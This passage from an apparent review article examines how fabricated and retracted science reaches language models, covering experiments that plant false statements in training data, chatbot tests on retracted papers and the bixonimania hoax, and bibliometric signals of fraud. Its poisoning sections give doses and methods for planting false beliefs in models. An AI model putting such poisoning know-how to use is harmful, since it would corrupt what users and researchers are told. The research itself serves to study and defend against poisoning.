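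Tian and Rizoiu next tried to repair models by training them on the true statements. Where false statements had replaced true ones in the original training, the repaired models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But they chose correctly in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than picking at random. Models that had the same repair training but had never seen the false statements chose correctly in 88.4%.

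The result was much milder when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones. The repaired models scored 82.7% in the game and did not differ consistently from models that had not been trained on false statements. This mixture is closer to most of science, where a fabricated paper joins a literature that also contains sound ones. The severe result is more relevant to a subject on which nearly everything is fabricated.

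### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over a range of fire-related conduct, but had charged only 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately.

The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed with neutral text. The passages made up 1.76% of the training text, or about 4,500 tokens, which is less than one average research paper. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text alone. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so anyone checking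 for that number would have missed the other eight.

A second test used newly written passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that paired the correct number, 24, with "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages that described charges never led to such claims, even with the inflated number. Similarly, a model trained on a fabricated paper could lose the invented survival rate but keep the claim that a gene drives a tumour, which could influence what a researcher studies next.

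To see whether the error would affect decisions, the researchers asked the models how many people police had charged, then checked whether each answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. As training went on, answers of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong results on the two thresholds rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained only on neutral text got 68 wrong, often because they answered 133, so the false posts explain only part of the final error rate. The difference between 86 and 68 is a fairer measure of their effect, but it comes from only three training runs per condition.

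### Effects that shrink or do not appear

After pretraining, a chatbot gets further training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that planted claims could survive this stage. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which favored chosen products or false facts, such as that California is larger than Texas. After the further training, the models still favored the planted answers more often than control models did. The researchers used at least about a million tokens for each planted comparison, as much as Alber and colleagues used in total.

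A more recent study is less alarming. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested doses of planted text from 0.001% to 0.1% on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The text favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, the smallest dose raised the preference for the favored company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After instruction training, the same dose left a difference of only 2.3 points.

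When Graf and colleagues used plain prose, the largest dose had no clear effect on the two largest models after instruction training. Of the forms they tested, plain prose is the closest to a journal article. But they tested for a preference between aircraft makers rather than a factual error, and instruction training includes many examples of how to answer balanced comparisons. Instruction training may do less to correct an invented finding about a protein, which no example is likely to mention.

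Gracia found the clearest null result for naturally occurring errors. In a test of 1,602 pairs of erroneous and corrected passages from EU laws, a legal model was no more likely than its general base model to favor the erroneous wording. On a second measure, which adjusted for passage length, the legal model favored the errors 4.1 points less often than the base model.

The result shows that a developer can train a model on many uncorrected errors without a measurable shift towards the erroneous wording. It doesn't prove that such errors are harmless, because the two versions of a passage often differ by a word or two, and the legal model may have been trained on each passage only a few times. The legal model also fills in missing words, unlike the models behind chatbots.

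Gracia also asked five chatbot models 59 questions about serious corrections to EU law. In 167 of 295 answers, the models gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. In the 127 answers where they gave one of the two, it was the erroneous version 57 times (45%). Guessing between the two would produce a similar figure, and Gracia included no questions about passages that had never needed correction. The results show that the models are unreliable on these points of law, but not that the uncorrected texts caused the unreliability.

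### Why mill papers differ from planted text

Most paper-mill products repeat a claim far less often than the text planted in these experiments. Tian and Rizoiu used 1,000 statements about each capital, and Alber and colleagues used 2,000 articles on one subject. A mill paper may state its main finding in the title, the abstract and a few later paragraphs, and the finding may otherwise appear only in papers that cite it.

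But opposition to the claim may be weaker too. Experimenters usually choose well-known facts because they need to know the right answer, and the model has already met those facts many times. Mills favor subjects about which few scientists have written. An invented example shows how much this matters:

| Subject | Papers supporting the false claim | Papers contradicting it | Share supporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
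| Well-known gene | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Well-known gene | 4 | 996 | 0.4% |
| Obscure microRNA | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The second and third rows have the same number of false papers. If the model repeated each claim as often as it appears in the training text, it would give the false claim about the gene in one of every 250 answers and the false claim about the microRNA in four of every five. If it always chose the more common claim, it would never be wrong about the gene and always be wrong about the microRNA.

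Real models also draw on related subjects. Suppose what a model has learned about other microRNAs counts as much as ten more papers against the claim. The supporting share for the obscure microRNA then falls from 80% to 4 in 15, or 27%, while the figures for the gene barely change. So what a model repeats about an obscure molecule may depend more on papers about related molecules than on papers about the molecule itself. This offers some protection if the related papers are sound, but fraud is concentrated in whole groups of thinly studied molecules.

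The example is also extreme. If each of five papers had an independent 20% chance of being fabricated, about the retraction rate for the least-studied molecules, at least four would be fabricated in fewer than 1% of cases. Paper mills reuse templates and subjects, so the true probability is probably higher. The four papers would also have to make the same claim, since four different claims would each be supported by only one paper, just like the sound claim.

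A more common danger is probably a single false paper that nobody has contradicted. Scientists who study an obscure molecule seldom repeat one another's experiments, so five papers may make five separate claims. If one of the five is fabricated, the other four will not contradict it, even if they are all sound. It is uncertain whether a model would learn a claim from one paper. The results on rare abbreviations suggest that small models often would not, but larger ones are more likely to. The most capable models today are far larger than any in these planting experiments.

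Mill papers may also do harm as a group, because those from one template all claim that some molecule controls a cancer and would make a good target for treatment. After training on hundreds of such papers, a model might give that answer about a molecule absent from its training data. Krestnikov's results make this plausible, since his models did not filter out most of the consistent false rules. But those results come from mathematics problems, and none of the experiments described here tested the idea on biology.

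The experiments give little reason to expect mill papers to make a model's answers about vaccines, common drugs or well-known genes less accurate. The risk is greater for specialised biomedical questions, which few patients ask but researchers ask often.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained the same model with and without known mill papers, which would be the most direct test. Researchers could start with a public corpus such as peS2o. Gracia's figures imply that about 2,700 of the retracted papers in peS2o have notices citing a paper mill or manipulated peer review, enough to write thousands of test questions.

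The experiment would need at least three versions of the model. Researchers would train one on the full corpus, one on the corpus without the mill papers, and one on the corpus without an equal number of sound papers on the same subjects and from the same years. The third version is needed because removing any paper on an obscure molecule leaves the model with less to learn from. They would then ask all three about the claims in the mill papers and compare the results for well-studied and little-studied subjects. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the answers vary by chance.

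Researchers would also have to decide what to do about articles that cite the mill papers. If reviews that repeat a false finding stay in the corpus, the experiment measures only what a developer would gain by deleting the retracted papers themselves. Removing the reviews too would give a better estimate of the total harm, but it would also remove much sound science.

A small version of the experiment would take little computing time. Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four nodes of a computing cluster. But a model that small may learn almost nothing from a single paper, so a null result would be weak evidence about the much larger models that people use. A reasonable compromise would be to continue training a larger model on recent biomedical papers, much as developers do when they adapt a model for medicine. Even then, the experiment would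 underestimate the total effect of paper mills, because every version of the corpus would still contain the fabricated papers that nobody has caught.

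## Tests of chatbots on retracted and invented papers

Without that experiment, the best evidence on finished chatbots comes from asking them about retracted or invented papers. These tests show what a user would read, but seldom whether a bad answer came from training or from a search. The results also depend heavily on what the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure.

### Retractions that ChatGPT did not mention

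Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested whether ChatGPT would mention a retraction unprompted. They ranked 56,705 retracted or disputed papers by the attention they had received in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, took the top 250, and kept the 217 that had usable abstracts. Publishers had retracted or withdrawn most of these, and the rest had corrections, formal warnings or public criticism. Choosing famous papers gave ChatGPT the best chance of mentioning their problems, since its training data probably mentioned those problems many times.

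In September 2024 the researchers sent each title and abstract 30 times to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without web search. They asked it to rate the paper on the four-point scale that the UK uses to assess university research. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average score fell between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading"). The model's training data ended in October 2023, but only eight of the papers first drew serious concerns after that, so the cutoff explains very little of the model's failure to mention problems.

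The researchers also accidentally submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13, close to the bottom of the scale. Part of the drop may be because a notice contains no research to praise. Still, the low scores suggest that the model could respond to a notice in its prompt but did not recall one from memory.

The test was a little unfair, because Thelwall and colleagues asked the model to rate the papers' quality and did not mention retraction. In a follow-up, they therefore took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the same model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers that publishers had retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. The model called the claim true in 44% of the 610 answers, consistent with research in 10% and partly true in 13%. It called a claim false in only seven answers, though in another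 22% of answers it described the claim as unsupported or not established.

The two-thirds figure is not an error rate, because a claim in a retracted paper can still be true. For example, one claim was that lawns left unmown in May attract more pollinators, which could be true. The researchers also had no comparison group of claims from sound papers, so their results don't show whether the retractions made the model more cautious. But at least one of the claims it endorsed was definitely false. It concerned the earliest known species of cheetah, whose only fossil was a forgery, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

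The model's answers consistently cast doubt on five claims, three of which were about covid-19 and either ivermectin, masks or vaccines. This fits the training experiments, in which a large amount of opposing text gave some protection, though OpenAI may also have trained the model to answer cautiously on these subjects. For another five claims, the model gave both positive and negative answers, so the answer a user got would have depended on chance.

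### Asking directly

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, published in April 2026, Thelwall asked three models whether papers had been retracted. The models were OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B, which anyone can download and run offline. None could search the web. The test used 161 of the famous papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS wrongly described 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 84% and DeepSeek 88%.

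The models had learned something about which papers were retracted, because they tended to recognise the same ones. All three identified the same 14 retracted papers, where chance would predict fewer than one. But asking several models would not help much, since 125 of the 161 papers were missed by all three. "No" answers often included the reason that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, as if the question could be answered from the text alone.

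The chatbots often gave wrong reasons for correct answers. Gemma attributed the retraction of the *Nature* superconductivity paper partly to "data fabrication". The official notice instead says the paper inaccurately described where the materials came from, how the researchers took the measurements and how they processed the data.

Thelwall tested the same models on 34,070 sound articles from eight MDPI journals, and they rarely misidentified one as retracted. They did so in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers (0.11%) when given the full text, and in 28 of a similar number (0.06%) when given only the title and abstract. Roughly half of the full-text answers were missing or in the wrong format, so these rates are less certain than is usual for such a large sample.

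As with the cancer classifier's flags, how far to trust a model's retraction claim depends on how common retractions are. Suppose a user asks about 100,000 papers, of which publishers have retracted 118, the average rate in Zhou and colleagues' survey. A model that performs like the average of these three, with titles and abstracts, would identify 18 of the 118 and wrongly flag about 57 sound papers. Three out of four of its retraction claims would be false. The same calculation gives very different results where retractions are common:

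| Share of papers that publishers have retracted | Chance that a paper is retracted if the model answers "yes" | Chance if it answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (all journals) | 24% | 0.10% |
| 10% (hypothetical) | 97% | 8.6% |
| 20% (the least-studied RNA molecules) | 99% | 17.5% |

In a suspect field, a "yes" is therefore a good reason to look up the paper, but a "no" is nearly useless in any field because it barely changes the odds. Both answers are probably less reliable for a typical paper-mill product, since the 15% average detection rate comes from some of the most publicised retractions in science.

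To check whether the false alarms might reflect real mistakes in the articles, Thelwall also asked the models whether each article contained "clear errors" in its methods. GPT OSS reported such errors in 58% to 95% of articles, depending on the journal. Gemma reported them in at least 97% of the articles from every journal, so its answers cannot identify the papers that deserve retraction. A manual check of 30 articles found some trivial slips, some false accusations and two plausible problems that were too complex to settle.

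### One author's papers

Konradin Metze and colleagues tested whether chatbots could identify the retracted papers in a reference list, as a careful author might ask them to do before submitting a manuscript. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, they gave 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, a list of 132 references in April 2025. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else on the site's leaderboard. Another 50 were papers by Boldt that had not been retracted, and 32 were by other people named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch does not report which chatbots could search the web.

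Missing a retracted paper and flagging a sound one both counted as errors. On average, the chatbots caught fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound ones. For his 100 papers, that means at least a quarter of those the chatbots called retracted were sound, and more than a third of those they cleared had been retracted.

The rate of false alarms was about 300 times as high as in Thelwall's test with titles and abstracts. The most likely explanation is that these references included the authors' names, while Thelwall's prompts left them out. A chatbot that associates Boldt with fraud may flag any paper with his name on it. His name is a sensible reason to check a paper, but it is not evidence that a journal retracted it. The chatbots also flagged about 4.5% of the papers by unrelated J. Boldts. Some of those errors may have come from the request,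 since asking which papers on a list are retracted implies that some are.

In July the researchers repeated the test with seven of the chatbots, using both the original prompt and a shorter one. Some answers now described papers as "worth double-checking" or "high-risk". Metze considers this hedging useless in practice. That seems too harsh if the warnings pick out the right papers, because an author could then check ten references by hand instead of 132. But a chatbot cannot replace a register if its list changes between April and July.

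### Tools that search for papers

A model with web search can look up a retraction instead of relying on its training data. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. Six were general chatbots, including Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5, and three were literature search tools. The study lists the tools' versions but does not record when the general chatbots searched the web.

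The researchers chose the ten most cited retracted papers, including Wakefield's vaccine paper and the hydroxychloroquine trial from Marseille, and five very recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it was retracted and why. They asked every question twice, and a tool had to get all five answers right to pass.

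| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers cited without a warning in overviews or lists | Repeated answers that changed the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |

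Fifteen papers are too few to rank the chatbots reliably. ChatGPT 5 passed for eight, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 27% to 79%. The failure of the three research products is clearer, because each passed for none of the 15 and so probably has a true pass rate below 22%. OpenEvidence, a medical tool analysed separately, passed for 2 of 13 papers, according to a preprint by Labenbacher and colleagues.

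An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong, although it would at least warn a reader. The scoring was more lenient on the overview questions, which a tool got right if it failed to find the retracted paper, so Copilot's low figure in the third column may reflect a weak search. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus each answered the overview questions correctly for at least seven papers but never passed, so they must have failed on questions about a paper that the researchers had named.

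One reason chatbots miss retractions may be that they rely on old copies of papers. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a test that librarians at a New York cancer hospital ran in August 2025. When they asked SciSpace whether a retracted article had been retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." The tool had probably stored the file before the retraction and was answering from its text alone. Consensus found the same article and gave no warning, although its link led to the publisher's site.

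Two smaller studies used the content of retracted papers. Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Labenbacher and colleagues cite the same study for a figure of more than 70% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with five out of 21.

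*AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) tested chatbots with one question for each of 93 retracted articles on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted article 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek only once. The study treats a match between question and article as a sign of how well a model could identify the source, so DeepSeek may have used fewer retracted articles because it failed to find them, rather than because it was more careful.

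In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on Gu's 21 papers. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools noted a retraction. These tools look up papers before answering, so the tools that were best at finding relevant studies were also the most likely to cite retracted ones. By August, Consensus cited only 5, after its developer had added better retraction data.

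### An invented disease

Chatbots are harder to test on fabricated papers that nobody has retracted, because researchers usually cannot be sure that a paper is false. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, solved this problem by inventing a disease, "bixonimania", which supposedly causes sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids in people who spend too long at a screen. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review) in early 2024. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".

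The team made the hoax easy to spot. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding and for "its work in advanced trickery". The light it calls blue has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. The preprint divides patients into skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale has six numbered types. It also cites articles about bixonimania from 2023, before the team invented the disease.

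Most of the jokes are outside the abstract, which reports 50 participants, a control group and a highly significant result in ordinary scientific language. A retrieval system that copied only the abstract into a prompt would leave out the made-up individuals and Sideshow Bob. It would include the odd skin types, but the model would have to know the real scale to notice them.

Chatbots soon repeated the claim. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. The second group is more worrying, because those users had never heard of bixonimania until a chatbot suggested it. Smithsonian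 magazine doesn't say how many answers failed by presenting the disease as real.

Doctors repeated it too. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. The study described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. After that, a chatbot could support the claim with a peer-reviewed article from PubMed Central, a standard source of training text.

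The journal took 16 months to retract the paper. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), cites three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and says the editors no longer trust the work. The authors disagreed with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* reported the hoax. The withdrawal page, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep), still lists the invented authors.

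### Learned or looked up

Osmanovic Thunström wanted a clear example of how text from the web passes through training into a model's answers. The replies from April 2024 are weak evidence of this, because those chatbots almost certainly had not trained on the hoax. The first blog post appeared in mid-March and the first preprint in late April, and developers need months to collect text, train a model and release it.

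Live search is a much better explanation, particularly for Copilot, which was built around Microsoft's search engine. The question may also have supplied part of the answer, since a chatbot given an unfamiliar disease name and a mention of blue light can write a plausible description without finding any source. The second preprint went up only in May, so none of the April replies can show that a chatbot read about "made-up individuals" and ignored the warning.

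By 2025 the preprints had been public long enough to enter training data, so a chatbot could have picked up the word "bixonimania" either in training or through web search. Researchers could have distinguished the two by asking each model about the symptoms with search switched off, and asking an older model whose training data ended in 2023 as a control. If only the newer model named bixonimania, it must have learned the word in training. The replies quoted in press accounts do not come from such a comparison.

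After the story in *Nature*, several chatbots began to answer that the disease is fake. This is better for users, but it does not show that the models had become better at judging evidence, because any system that searches for the disease can now find news reports, a retraction and a withdrawal notice describing the hoax. Testing their judgement would require a new hoax that nobody has exposed, and the *Cureus* paper shows why researchers might hesitate to plant one.

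### Old models and missing searches

None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the chatbots people use now. The newest chatbot in any of the retraction tests is ChatGPT 5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-4o mini was a budget model even in 2024, and Thelwall's three offline models could not look anything up.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026), the most recent large test of models' references, asked models to supply references for passages of biomedical text, then checked whether the cited papers existed and whether the details were correct. As the title indicates, the models still made mistakes. But an accurate reference to a retracted paper would presumably pass this check.

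Larger models recall more rare facts, so they should also recall more retractions. Thelwall's results support this only slightly. The largest model did best, but it caught just four more papers than Gemma, which is less than a quarter of its size, and Gemma did better than the much larger DeepSeek.

Search should help more when a user asks whether a paper has been retracted, because the notice is usually free to read and easy to find. A chatbot is less certain to check when the user only asks for an overview of a topic. Several of the tools tested in 2025 searched the literature and still cited retracted papers without noting the retractions. Consensus improved within two months of adding retraction data, which suggests that the problem was missing data rather than a weak model.

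Repeating the older tests on current models would take little work. Asking chatbots about Thelwall's 61 claims, with search on and off and mixed with similar claims from sound papers, would show whether newer models treat retracted findings any differently. Even a good result would not show how they handle bad papers that no journal or server has retracted or withdrawn yet. The second bixonimania preprint, for example, stayed online for 23 months before the server withdrew it.

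## Bibliometric signals tested against fraud and failed replication

When no publisher has acted on a bad paper, a reader or a program can still check how often other authors cite it, where it appeared and who wrote it. These bibliometric signals are easy to collect for millions of papers, but they help to identify fraud only if they differ between sound and unsound papers and a fraudster cannot easily buy them.

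The likelihood ratio expresses how well a warning sign works. It is the share of bad papers that have the sign divided by the share of sound papers that have it, and it updates the odds that a paper is bad:

odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose one paper in 20 on some topic is bad, so the odds that a given paper is bad are 1 to 19. A warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises those odds to 4 to 19, or a 17% chance, while a sign with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

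Researchers have tested bibliometric signals against retraction and replication, in which a new team tests the same claim on new data. Retractions depend on which papers someone has investigated, whereas a replication team can choose papers that nobody suspects. But a failed replication is rarely a sign of fraud. The original result may have been a fluke, or the new study may have differed in an important way.

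### Citation counts

A citation count measures how much attention a paper has received. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citation counts for 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure.

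Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, though they could not test this. The citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and those that replicated was largest for *Nature* and *Science*. Only 21 of the retested studies came from these two journals, so a few famous papers may account for much of the average gap.

A larger sample did not show the same pattern. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) examined 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded, and found that citations did not predict the outcome, though the estimate leaned slightly towards more replication among highly cited papers. In cancer biology, *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses* found that fully replicated studies had received more citations in patents and policy documents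 than the others. The most reasonable conclusion is that a high citation count is neither good evidence that a paper is sound nor a sign of error.

Dougherty and Horne also used results from a program that recalculates published statistics to find inconsistencies. Of 45,144 articles, 12.6% contained at least one error that changed whether a result was statistically significant. These articles had a mean of 52.1 citations, compared with 46.8 for the rest. With a sample this large, the evidence for a difference is strong, but the difference is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is too small to be useful for judging any single article.

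Citation counts fall after a failed replication, though slowly. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers and estimated that a published failure to replicate reduced later citations by 14% on average. At that rate, a paper that would have gained 100 citations would still gain 86. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had earlier found no significant change, but in a smaller sample of papers.

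### Journal impact factor

The impact factor describes a journal's average paper, so it is at best indirect evidence about any one paper. Dougherty and Horne found about four significance errors per 100 statistical tests in journals with the lowest impact factors, and slightly under two in those with the highest. Almost all of the improvement came between impact factors of 0 and 2, and a journal with an impact factor of 10 was hardly more accurate than one with a factor of 3. A very low impact factor may therefore be a mild warning.

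Higher-ranked journals did no better on the other two measures. The statistical evidence behind their significant results was very slightly weaker, and their papers seemed less likely to replicate, though the data barely favored that conclusion over no relationship.

Prestigious journals also publish unreliable cancer research. Jennifer Byrne, who studies errors in gene research, and her colleagues checked nucleotide sequences in papers from two leading journals. They found wrongly identified sequences in 18% of the *Molecular Cancer* papers they examined and in 40% of a selected group of *Oncogene* papers, so the second figure is not a rate for the whole journal. These errors do not prove fraud, and without lower-ranked journals for comparison, the audit cannot show whether prestige helps a little or not at all. But readers who trusted these papers because of the journal would often have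 been relying on an experiment that did not test the gene named in the paper.

*Analysis of Cancer Research Discussion Text and References* (Whamond, Barnett and Byrne) found 22 retracted paper-mill papers in eight high-impact cancer journals, all with impact factors of 7 or more. The papers' discussion sections often repeated background information and cited new references to support it. This pattern could help readers spot similar papers, but it also appears in sound ones.

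### Indexing, blacklists and the price of a paper

A journal indexed in Scopus or Web of Science met certain standards when the index last assessed it. Universities often require papers in indexed journals, so paper mills sell them. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collects 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses registered or apparently operating in India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The dataset contains 51,812 prices, many from repeated listings of the same product.

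Scopus appears in 12,012 of the advertisements (64%) and Web of Science in 5,136 (27%). One Russian business posted more than two-thirds of all the advertisements, so these percentages do not describe the world market. But four of the seven businesses never name the journal that will publish a paper. They often state only the journal's index and approximate rank, such as "Scopus Q1" (the top quarter of journals in a field). Their customers are buying publication in a journal with that index and rank, and may not know or care which journal it is.

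The median price falls with each place on the author list:

| Place on the author list | Median advertised price |
|---|---|
| First | $788 |
| Second | $676 |
| Third | $570 |
| Fourth | $560 |
| Fifth | $420 |

Everyone on the author list gets the same paper, so the higher price for first authorship probably reflects how much employers value it. However, the figures combine very different markets. Richardson and colleagues did not test whether papers in higher-ranked journals cost more. Such a test would need to compare prices within one business, because prices also seem to depend on what customers in each country can afford.

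The advertisements do not reliably describe what a customer receives. Mill papers often appear in a different journal from the one advertised. The Russian business added 17,763 fake contracts to its website after it learned that researchers were monitoring it. The dataset excludes these contracts.

BuyTheBy lists no prices for citations, although citation mills sell them and the company in Guangzhou offered them to Bernhard Sabel. The price of a whole paper gives a rough ceiling. All five places on a paper cost about $3,000 at the median prices, and the retracted mill papers that Whamond and colleagues studied had a median of 42 references. Someone who bought all five places and filled the reference list with their own work would therefore pay about $72 per citation, with the paper included. A mill that added citations to papers it was already selling could presumably charge much less.

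A blacklist names bad journals, whereas an index lists accepted ones, and a blacklist is harder to corrupt with money. Acuña and colleagues' classifier flagged an estimated 38% of questionable journals and about 3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 14. A flag is a strong warning about a journal, though not about every paper in it. Blacklists are always somewhat out of date. Brokers replace the journals that an index drops, and a paper mill's article in a newly captured journal would pass both the index and blacklist checks.

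### Authors and institutions

Dougherty and Horne could also test whether the first author's reputation predicted replication for 100 of the replicated psychology studies. Neither the author's citations nor the prestige of the author's institution did. The data were 67 times as likely if institutional prestige had no effect as under the alternative they tested. How surprising other researchers found a result was a better predictor. Surprising results seemed to replicate less often, but even that evidence was inconclusive.

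An author's earlier retractions seem more relevant to fraud, but *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* found that 89.5% of the 148,508 authors it identified on retracted papers had only one retraction. For those authors, a search for earlier retractions would have found nothing when the paper came out. The search is more useful for the 1,482 authors with at least five retractions.

Besides authorship slots on papers, the Indian business in BuyTheBy advertised textbook editorships, inventor credits on patents and a "national" award. Some of its "UK design patents" were design registrations, which protect only a product's appearance. An employer or a program that counts such items as signs of reputation would credit the buyer for all of them.

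### Retraction status and comments

Retraction status is harder to buy and is the most precise of these signals. Records from ten publishers contain 46,087 retractions and only 98 reinstatements, so publishers rarely reverse a retraction. However, not every retracted finding is false.

Retractions also come late. The median time from publication to retraction was 4.3 years at PLOS, about a year and a half at Elsevier, and 41 days at IEEE, though 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions came with little or no explanation. Except at the fastest publishers, a paper that is later retracted will usually carry no warning when a model trains on it or retrieves it within a year of publication.

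Many bad papers are never retracted, so the lack of a retraction only slightly reduces the risk that a paper is bad. Publishers had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers in Richardson's data. If 5% of papers on a topic were bad and publishers retracted the same share of those, 3.6% of the remaining papers would still be bad.

Comments on PubPeer can appear years before a retraction. Lou and colleagues found that nearly all the commented papers they inspected had drawn serious concerns, but they did not test how many of those concerns were correct. Most papers have no comments because nobody has looked at them closely. Posting a comment is free, so a rival could make a false accusation or a paper's author could answer criticism under another name. But a good comment points to something others can check, such as two identical images. A program that reads the comment and examines the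 images has much better evidence than one that only counts comments.

### Forecasting replication

Signals that are weak alone might work better in combination. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the SCORE programme partly to find out whether people or machines could predict which findings would replicate. Its researchers took claims from papers in the social and behavioural sciences published from 2009 to 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports replication attempts on 164 of these papers, of which 49% produced a significant result in the same pattern as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

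These attempts were generally large enough to detect effects of the original size, so small samples do not explain most of the failures. But the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen ways of judging a replication. These measures disagree so much that no signal could predict replication very accurately, which is one reason to expect low correlations in such tests.

Human forecasters still did fairly well. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports accuracies of 76% for structured group discussion and 78% for prediction markets, in which participants bet on the results. Guessing would be right about half the time. The reported accuracies come from whichever scoring method worked best, so they may be slightly too high.

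None of the three automated methods predicted replication consistently. Andrew Tyner told The New York Times (2026) that the machine predictions were "still not that impressive". But the programme began in 2019, so its results are weak evidence of how well the best current models could predict replication after reading a whole paper.

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared the programme's measures with one another. Replication had a median correlation of 0.23 with the human and machine forecasts. Measures of repeatability had a median correlation of only 0.08, ignoring direction, with other possible indicators of credibility. If half of all findings replicated and an indicator with a correlation of 0.08 divided them into two equal groups, about 54% of the favored group would replicate, compared with 46% of the other. With a correlation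 of 0.23, the figures would be about 62% and 38%.

### The writing style of fraudulent papers

A program could instead look for signs of fraud in the text. In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years, nearly all of them also matched by topic. Because of this matching, a classifier could not succeed just by recognising a bad journal.

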